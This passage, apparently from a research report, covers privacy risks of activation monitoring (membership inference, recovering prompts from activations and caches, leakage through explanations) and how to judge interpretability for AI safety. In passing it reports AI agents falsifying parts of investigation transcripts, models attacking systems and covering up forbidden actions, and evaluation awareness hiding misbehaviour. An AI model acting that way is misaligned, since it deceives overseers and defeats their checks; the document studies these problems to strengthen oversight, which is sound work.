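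In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each layer to separate members (texts in the training data) from non-members. For the pre-training data of Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, the AUROC rose sharply in the early layers and peaked at 0.78 around layer 20. For two sets of conversations used to fine-tune another model, Tulu3, it peaked at only 0.553 and 0.605, both at the second-to-last layer.

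The 0.78 result may be misleading because the members in that test came from before a cutoff date and the non-members from after it, so a probe could do well just by detecting how recent a text is. The researchers checked this with a classifier that used only word frequencies and surface statistics, and the probe did much better. But activations may contain signs of a text's date that those features don't capture.

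When the researchers instead chose the members at random from a set of maths problems, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers before fine-tuning and from 0.30 to 0.55 afterwards. The probe therefore detected no clear trace of fine-tuning, although a score based on the loss reached an AUROC of 0.61. The test used only a few dozen problems from each group, so it could have missed a weak signal.

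### Stored information and readout

Dai and colleagues also asked whether training changes what a model stores about its training texts or how it uses that information. For each layer ℓ, they measured how well the layer predicts the next token of a text:

D(ℓ) = baseline loss − loss of a probe trained on layer ℓ

U(ℓ) = baseline loss − loss when the model's own output layer reads layer ℓ

The baseline uses only how common each token is. If its loss is 6, the probe's is 3 and the output layer's is 4, then D is 3 and U is 2, so the layer contains information that the output layer can't yet decode. To isolate the effect of membership, the researchers subtracted the change in each score for non-members from the change for members.

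Ordinary fine-tuning increased both scores more for members, so it changed both the stored information and the readout. Auditors can also bring out signs of membership with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reconstructing suspected training texts. When the researchers tested this, it mainly affected the readout, which got worse overall but less so for members, leaving them ahead by 0.18 to 0.20 nats at the final layer on two sets of maths problems. There was no comparable difference in D. Someone who can train a model further may therefore be able to expose traces that were already there.

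In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2-7B on 64 maths problems, held back 64 similar ones, and measured how well the loss separated the two groups.

| Training | AUROC of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning on written solutions, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, one pass | 0.493 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, two passes | 0.494 |

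A membership test based on the model's loss detected nothing after reinforcement learning, but the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems it had trained on and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the final gap is 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points. The result suggests that a membership test can miss an effect if it measures something the training did not directly change.

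### Checking for leakage

A developer could use membership inference to check a fine-tuned model as follows:

1. Before training, hold back a random sample of the sensitive records. Random selection prevents the two groups from differing systematically in date, style or source.
2. After training, compare the loss on both groups, and subtract any difference that existed before training.
3. Train a classifier on the text alone. If it can separate the groups, the comparison is unfair. If the developer uses a probe, retraining it with shuffled labels should give an AUROC near 0.5.
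4. Report how many members the test identifies at a very low false positive rate.

The last step matters because an average can hide a serious leak. Suppose a test identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, yet it exposes ten of every 1,000 members. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, recommends reporting results at a false positive rate of 1% or lower.

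The loss is the obvious baseline for this check because it needs only the model's output probabilities. It did better than the probe on the randomly chosen problems, so there is little reason yet to use activations instead.

### Why an activation can reveal the text behind it

A 1,000-token prompt takes about 15,000 bits to store if the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (1,000 × log₂ 32,000). An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, so a single activation has room for the whole prompt, although the model could still lose information by mapping two different prompts to the same activation.

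Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Under their assumptions, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. The proof assumes that:

- the model is built from smooth mathematical functions and has a limited prompt length;
- its weights start at random values from a continuous distribution;
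- training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps.

Real training often violates the third assumption. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that the theory doesn't cover low-precision training or the common practice of clipping large updates.

For real models, the experiments therefore matter as much as the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same activation. Von Strauss found no such pairs at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits.

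Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's activations, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. They needed the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. If every prompt has its own last activation, that activation alone should be enough in principle to recover the prompt, but they did not have an efficient way to do it. A log of every token's activations is therefore a much more immediate risk than one that keeps a single activation per conversation.

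In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) studied a monitoring threat in which an outside safety auditor with permission to read activations secretly keeps them. From the middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model, they recovered most of a 4,112-token medical message, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. Some mistakes were close substitutes, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", which would hardly protect the patient. Probes often read the middle layers too, so an operator can't assume that those activations are too abstract to identify anyone.

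That attack required the model's weights. An auditor without the weights could still train a separate model to translate activations into text, using activations from their own messages. This worked well on medical messages but much worse on code, which was unlike the training examples.

Dong and colleagues tried several defences. Rounding the model's numbers barely affected how much text could be recovered. Adding noise to the input did prevent recovery, but only at levels that reduced the model to guessing on a general knowledge test. They recommend confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing. The defences they tested had to leave the activations usable by the rest of the model, but a monitor's stored copy only has to support later analysis. An operator could therefore compress or distort that copy much more, then test how well a probe still works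 and how much text can still be recovered.

Activations can also remain outside the monitoring system. To save computation, services often cache the values that a model's attention layers calculated for earlier tokens. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites work that recovered the prompt from one layer of this cache. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache. Its developers report that attempts to recover the prompt then produce only noise, and that the model loses almost no accuracy. An operator that promises to delete activations should also promise to delete this cache.

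### Leakage through explanations

Research on leakage through explanations began with simpler models. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant how much each detail on the form contributed to the decision. In 2021, Shokri and colleagues showed that such explanations could reveal whether a record was in the model's training data. The numbers in an explanation tend to vary more for records near the boundary between two decisions, and training affects where that boundary lies relative to the training records. How much the explanations revealed depended on the data and on how closely the model had fitted it.

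Later work found the same problem in other kinds of explanation, including those that explain a complex model by training a simpler one to imitate it. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership inference succeeded more often on the simpler models than on the originals. Oksuz and colleagues report that the defences in *DeepLeak* (2026), which clip, mask or add noise to explanations, reduced membership leakage by 46.5–95% while making the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

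An explanation can also reveal the input it explains. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is a fixed weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a precise explanation can reveal the exact input. Oksuz and colleagues describe successful attacks of this kind on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacks did not require a person's record to be in the training data. Training with differential privacy would not prevent them, because it protects training records rather than the inputs users send later.

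Most of this evidence comes from tabular data and images. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature tests on language models, so the percentages may not apply to SAE features or written explanations of activations.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) provide the most direct evidence of this leakage in language models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context. If a user asks how to arrange cover for a ward round, an explanation might describe them as a doctor even though the message never says so. The explanations also sometimes quote sentences from the conversation word for word.

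A capable language model could probably infer the same traits from the original conversation. Explanations add risk when the operator deletes the conversation but keeps the explanations, or gives them to people who were not allowed to read the conversation. An explanation also turns a vague clue into a searchable statement. That statement may be false, since NLAs invent details, and a wrong guess about someone's job or health could remain in a company's records.

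Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained NLAs for several popular open models. The release helps outside researchers, but someone who stole suitable activations from one of those models would also not have to train a tool to interpret them.

### What a monitoring system should keep

A probe can read an activation, produce a score and discard the activation immediately. An operator that wants to investigate incidents later has to decide what else to store.

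| What the operator keeps | What an investigator can do later | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One score per conversation | Count alarms and find accounts with repeated alarms | That a detector for some topic responded |
| A score for every token | Find where the detector responded | The same, with its position in the conversation |
| Active SAE features | Search for concepts that no probe covered | Topics, and possibly much of the activation |
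| Activations | Run new probes or an NLA | Possibly the whole text |
| NLA explanations | Read and search them | Personal traits, quotations and false claims |
| The text and the exact model version | Recompute all of the above | The whole text |

**Scores or activations.** A score reveals much less than an activation because many activations produce the same score. The medicine probe from earlier, with w = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1, gives a score of 2 to both (2, −1, 0.5) and (3, 7, 0). But scores from many different probes narrow down which activation produced them, and as many independent linear probes as there are numbers in the activation determine it completely. Even a single score can be sensitive, for example if the probe detects suicidal thoughts.

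Storing activations adds little while an operator still has the text and the same version of the model, because it can run the text through the model again and get nearly the same activations. Stored activations are therefore most useful once the text is gone, which is when the user has most reason to think that nobody can read it. They also take up far more space than the text. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation occupy about 8 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes.

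Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should treat stored activations as the user's own words, with the same legal protection. They note that Hamburg's data protection authority has argued that a model's weights are not personal data, but that its reasoning did not cover activations computed from users' prompts. The safest policy is to delete activations, SAE features and explanations when the conversation is deleted, whether on schedule or earlier by the user. This should include any activations from real traffic that developers saved to train new probes.

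Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating explanations as sensitive data by encrypting them, limiting access and logging every query. Someone reviewing alarms may need only the score and the relevant passage, while an investigator could get permission to run an NLA on one case. Adding noise to the answers is weak protection if a person can repeat a query many times and average the results.

An operator can usually tell a user which rule blocked their request without showing them a list of features. An outside auditor may need more information. The operator could let the auditor run approved tools on its computers and take away only the results, which would prevent the secret copying that Dong and colleagues describe. But the auditor would have to trust the operator's software and its selection of cases. For published examples, operators can use artificial conversations or real ones from users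 who have agreed.

These choices trade an investigator's need for evidence against the privacy of users who have not agreed to have their data kept. If an operator stores only scores and later discovers that its probe missed a type of attack, it can't search old conversations for that attack. Keeping everything would make such a search possible, but nearly all the stored data would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

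One compromise is to preserve the text only after an alarm. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 attacks, an operator that saved every conversation the probe flagged would keep about 7,000 harmless ones. Saving only those that the more effective second check also flagged would reduce this to 350, but the operator would lose the evidence from the nine attacks that the probe missed and the four that the second check wrongly cleared.

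The operator could study such misses by keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations from users who have consented. This would help measure false alarms and distribution shift, but people planning an attack are unlikely to consent.

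## Judging whether interpretability made a system safer

Users lose some privacy when a company monitors a model's activations, so the company should be able to show what they get in return. Nobody can check a claim such as "interpretability improved our safety testing" unless the company names a failure, measures how often it happens with the method in place, and estimates how often it would happen with the best cheaper alternative.

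Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't publish structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify. When a model scores well on an alignment test, it is also hard to tell whether training taught it to behave well or only to do well on the test.

### Six questions for an outsider

1. **Is there ground truth?** Somebody has to know the right answer without using the tool under test. This is possible with planted flaws, attacks that testers wrote themselves and passages from known training data, but not with a model's unstated suspicions. The best substitute is then agreement between methods that would fail for different reasons, which is what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for when they audited Claude Opus 4.6.
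2. **Does the method beat the cheapest baseline?** A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples and computing budget, and sets their thresholds to produce the same rate of false alarms.
3. **Does it hold on unfamiliar data?** The test data should come from a source that the developers did not use to train the method or to choose between designs. For example, the mean linear probe for Gemini missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones.
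4. **Does intervention confirm the explanation?** If an explanation is right, changing the part of the model it identifies should change the behaviour in the predicted way, and by more than an equally large random change would. This matters for repairs and for accounts of why a model did something, but less for a monitor.
5. **Does it survive pressure?** A result from before anyone had a reason to defeat the method may overstate how well it will work once attackers, or further training, push against it.
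6. **Does anyone act on the result?** An alarm prevents nothing if nobody responds to it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why the last question matters. OpenAI's current monitor of written reasoning was not running at the time, but according to the company's report on the incident, it would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

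Henry (2026) adds in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the investigators seem not to have used the models' internals. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. Henry found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The incident is not evidence against white-box tools, because apparently nobody tried them, though they might not have helped.

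### Applying the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of useful work. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

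The audit does well on the baseline question. The best method was a steering vector built from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. The obvious black-box alternative is to make the tests more realistic, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect to become very difficult as models improve. Anthropic also acted on the result, since the work was part of its pre-release audit.

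The evidence is weaker on ground truth and intervention. The misbehaviour was visible in the transcripts, but nobody could observe what the model believed. Steering may also have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect, which the DeepMind team calls a core difficulty of such work. Another reason for doubt is that the features' natural activity was only weakly linked to misbehaviour. The audit therefore gave good reason to distrust the 0% figure, but 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

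### Are SAE probes better than plain probes?

The baseline question has received the most thorough study in work on sparse autoencoders. An SAE probe works like a plain one but reads z, the amounts of the SAE's features, instead of the activation itself:

f = u·z + b, with most of the numbers in u set to zero.

Researchers had reasons to expect SAE probes to work better. If each feature stands for one concept, the probe can use only the few concepts that matter. It might then need fewer examples and stay more accurate under distribution shift. People could also read the list of features to see what the probe had learned.

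In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes add anything to ordinary classifiers. They used 113 classification datasets and included difficult conditions, such as very few examples, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they picked the best of several ordinary classifiers using validation data and measured its performance on the test set. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. Adding the probes did not consistently improve test performance.

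This design avoids the common mistake of treating chance wins as evidence that a method helps. If two methods are equally good and their scores are noisy, each will win on about half of the datasets by chance. A researcher could then report more than 50 datasets on which SAE probes came first, even though a developer would gain nothing by using them.

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), after trying to detect harmful intent in prompts. A plain linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team predicted. Training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation,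 which suggests that the SAE discarded some of the relevant information. The two studies are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both.

In the OpenAI study *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment and violence in text, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. When the monitor could not run the model on any extra text, SAE probes outperformed plain probes.

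### Why the studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that the probes combined information across tokens differently. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage. They kept the about 1,000 features for which this value differed most, on average, between positive and negative examples. Their plain probes used either the last token's activations or the highest value of each activation dimension across tokens.

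Taking the highest value works much better for features than for raw activations. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and an SAE has learned three features: "threat" in the direction (1, 1), "weather" in (1, −1) and "cooking" in (−1, 1). The table shows two short texts.

| Text | Activations of its two tokens | Highest value of each number | Highest amount of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
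| Contains a threat | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) | threat 1, weather 0, cooking 0 |
| Mentions weather and cooking | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | threat 0, weather 1, cooking 1 |

The raw maximums are identical, so no plain probe that uses them can distinguish the texts, whereas the SAE probe easily can. But a plain probe could also distinguish them without an SAE if it scored each token separately and kept the highest score. With w = (1, 1), it would give the first text 2 and the second 0. The Gemini probes that average scores over short windows work in much the same way.

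Tillman and Mossing's summary of earlier research supports this explanation. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team found little or no benefit from SAEs except when taking the highest values across tokens, and that both teams found attention probes helpful. An attention probe on the original activations would therefore have been a stronger baseline.

The SAEs also differed. OpenAI trained a very large one, with 512,000 features, on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chat. Chat data helped DeepMind's SAE, so the chat training may explain part of the difference in results. The tasks may matter too, because a single violent sentence can determine the label for a long passage, which favors a method that records the strongest sign anywhere in the text.

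### What counts as the cheapest baseline

The choice of baseline also depends on how much computation and labelled data are available. Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model whether a passage contained a category such as harassment was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data. When extra computation was available, they recommended **prompted probing**, in which the developer adds a question about the category to the passage and trains a probe on the model's activations for the combined text. This method needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well.

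Where the question goes has a large effect on cost. If a conversation has L tokens, each question has q tokens and there are N categories to check, the extra tokens to process are

question before and after the passage: N × (L + q)

question only after the passage: L + N × q.

In the second case, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every category. With a 2,000-token conversation, 50-token questions and ten categories, the model processes 20,500 extra tokens in the first case and 2,500 in the second. A plain probe or an SAE probe requires no extra tokens.

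An SAE probe that uses 1,000 features needs about 1,000 times as much arithmetic per token as a plain linear probe. If activations have 8,000 numbers, that is still only 0.1% of what a monitor with 8 billion weights would need. Most of the compute goes into training the SAE, which makes more sense if a company can use the same SAE for many monitors.

These studies support only a fairly narrow use of SAE probes, as a low-compute monitor where a well-designed plain probe has not worked well enough. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think SAEs are better at revealing things researchers would not have thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

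### The dispute over interpretability as a safety strategy

The poor results for SAEs have added to a wider dispute about whether interpretability should be central to AI safety. The argument that it should be depends on five premises.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that behaviour alone can't show that a powerful model is safe. Developers don't design a model's internal workings, so they can't rule out that it has learned to deceive people, and a deceptive model would try to hide the deception. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems work.

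The AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that preventing deception by other means was more workable than looking for it inside a model. One alternative is to have models reason in text that people can read, but this has become less dependable. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This strengthens the case for developing white-box methods, but it isn't evidence that the existing ones work.

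In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that models are too complex for people to understand what happens inside them. A model's behaviour comes from huge numbers of small interactions, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may leave out something important. They also point to techniques, including saliency maps and SAEs, that attracted a lot of attention and then disappointed. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity across a network instead of trying to explain it part by part.

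Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They think near-complete reverse engineering is still far off, partly because SAEs' reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, but they argue that partial understanding can still be useful, as it was for Sonnet 4.5. The two sides are closer than they seem, because probes and steering vectors use the kind of broad pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. The criticism is strongest against claims that a model has no hidden problem, since the problem could lie in the part the explanation leaves out.

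Segerie thought interpretability tools could not reliably find a deceptive model. Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, largely agreed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The tools make errors, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda also sees no route to high reliability through black-box methods, so he recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

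Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That is less demanding than ruling out deception in a particular model, so the goal could be met even if Nanda is right about the limits of interpretability.

The value of an extra layer depends on whether it catches what the other layers miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and a white-box audit misses 60%. If their errors are independent, both methods miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If the audit catches only models that the tests also catch, the combination still misses 30%. In the best case, the audit catches every model that the tests miss. Auditors should therefore report both the white-box method's overall detection rate and how many problems it found that other methods missed.

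Amodei wanted companies, academics and governments to speed up interpretability research so that the tools would be ready in time, because AI was improving so quickly. Hendrycks and Hiscott see little in the field's record to suggest that more effort will lead to a breakthrough. By late 2026, Anthropic was using the tools to investigate real incidents, but its investigators still called the findings from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive on their own.

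Interpretability is worth the effort only if that effort would not do more good elsewhere. Segerie examined many of the benefits researchers had proposed and concluded that other methods were usually better suited to achieving them. Segerie also warned that interpretability could do harm by helping developers build more capable models or by giving them a false sense of control.

The answer to the first objection depends on the job. An auditor who can edit a prompt and rerun the model usually has little need for white-box tools, but a company that has to monitor millions of conversations does need them, because a probe uses far less compute than a second language model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. Developers who follow that advice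 will avoid many of the cases Segerie criticised.

### Google DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

The DeepMind team adopted this approach itself. In December 2025, it announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, partly because it was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It would now work on problems whose solutions could help make advanced AI safe, and measure its progress on **proxy tasks**, which researchers can test on today's models and which should indicate progress towards a more distant goal.

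For example, if the distant goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, the proxy task would be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. Other proxy tasks include finding a hidden goal that researchers planted in a model, and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team still allows exploratory research, but suggests limiting it to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task that can confirm the findings.

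The team's experience with SAEs was a major reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. The designs improved, but nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful for safety. The team learned far more from trying to use SAEs for specific tasks.

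Researchers may get better at the proxy without getting closer to the real goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions in a model's reasoning. Suppose it catches 95% of the lies in a benchmark where every lie contains such an admission. If only one in ten real lies contains an admission, the detector will catch about 9.5% of real lies.

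The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal, test on different data, and replace the proxy if it no longer tracks the goal. That should catch differences researchers can think of and test. It helps less when they have no examples of the real problem, as with a model that hides its goals and never admits to them. Cooney and colleagues faced this difficulty because they could include only lies visible in the written reasoning.

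The objection is a good reason to use several different proxies and to keep some research that doesn't depend on any of them, but not to go back to measures such as reconstruction error, which are even further from the real goal. The DeepMind team describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several and wants it to continue, but would judge it, too, by its practical results. The team also admits that some of its urgency depends on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive within two to five years.

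### Anthropic's shift to present-day safety work

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly worked on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research into how models think and generalise.

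Lindsey attributes the change largely to growing demand. Models now do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is a natural way to find out.

Both laboratories have therefore moved towards practical work, but their decisions are not evidence that it succeeds. Strong demand for a tool can also lead people to rely on it too early. For example, investigators who urgently need to know whether a model had doubts may give too much weight to the only tool they have for finding out.

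### When an audit finds nothing

A weak detector can make a company feel safer than it is. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the risks of interpretability. The danger is greatest when auditors search for a hidden flaw and don't find one.

How reassuring this should be depends on two rates. Let s be the detection rate, meaning the share of flawed models in which the auditors would find the flaw, and f the share of sound models that they would wrongly report as flawed. After an audit that finds nothing,

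new odds of a flaw = old odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f).

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that its model has a hidden goal, and its auditors never raise false alarms.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 15% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

In the auditing game with the chocolate-loving model organism, agents with an NLA and no training data found the hidden objective at most 15% of the time. At that rate, a clean audit should lower the company's estimate only from 20% to 17.5%. If the auditors also wrongly flagged 10% of sound models, the estimate would fall only to 19.1%. A clean audit provides no information when auditors are as likely to flag a sound model as a flawed one.

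Repeating a weak audit helps less when every repeat can miss the same hidden goals. If five audits each had an independent 15% chance of finding a hidden goal, five clean results would lower the estimated chance that the model has one from 20% to 10%. But suppose this tool can't find half of all hidden goals, and each audit has a 30% chance of finding the others. The average detection rate is still 15%, but five clean audits lower the estimate only to 12.7%, and no number of repeats can lower it below 11.1%. Using a different kind of tool would help more than repeating the audit.

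The detection rate is uncertain because it usually comes from tests on planted flaws. If natural flaws are harder to find, the true rate could be closer to the one in the first row of the table than the one in the second. An auditor who reports a clean result should say which flaws the tool has found in tests, how often it found them, and how closely they resemble the flaws that matter.

A clean audit can increase risk if the company responds by dropping another safeguard. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden goal, which would cause serious harm unless a monitor stopped it, and the monitor works half the time. Before the audit, the chance of harm is 20% × 0.5 = 10%. If a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden goal to 17.5%, but the company then switches off the monitor, the chance of harm rises to 17.5%.

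Auditors can also miss a problem because their search leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found these transcripts only while gathering material to share with METR.

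The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is much more reassuring than the first because the search covered far more transcripts and found all the known cases, a small test of its detection rate. The search didn't use interpretability, but white-box audits have the same coverage problem when auditors examine only a few layers or tokens.

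### How much weight METR gave to white-box evidence

An outside review of Anthropic's safety claims shows that white-box evidence still plays a limited role. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. One step in the argument is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Evidence from internals would fit most naturally in the assessment, since Anthropic has used such evidence in earlier audits. The report also warns that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

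METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

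White-box evidence about the models' goals was therefore not decisive. If the main reason to think the models are safe is that their capabilities are limited, that reason will weaken as the models improve, and developers will need better evidence about the models' goals.

The terms of the review also limited how much weight METR could give to such evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge the company's account of its evidence but could not rerun its tools. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future work. Ideally, reviewers could also test the tools on planted flaws that Anthropic's auditors had not seen.
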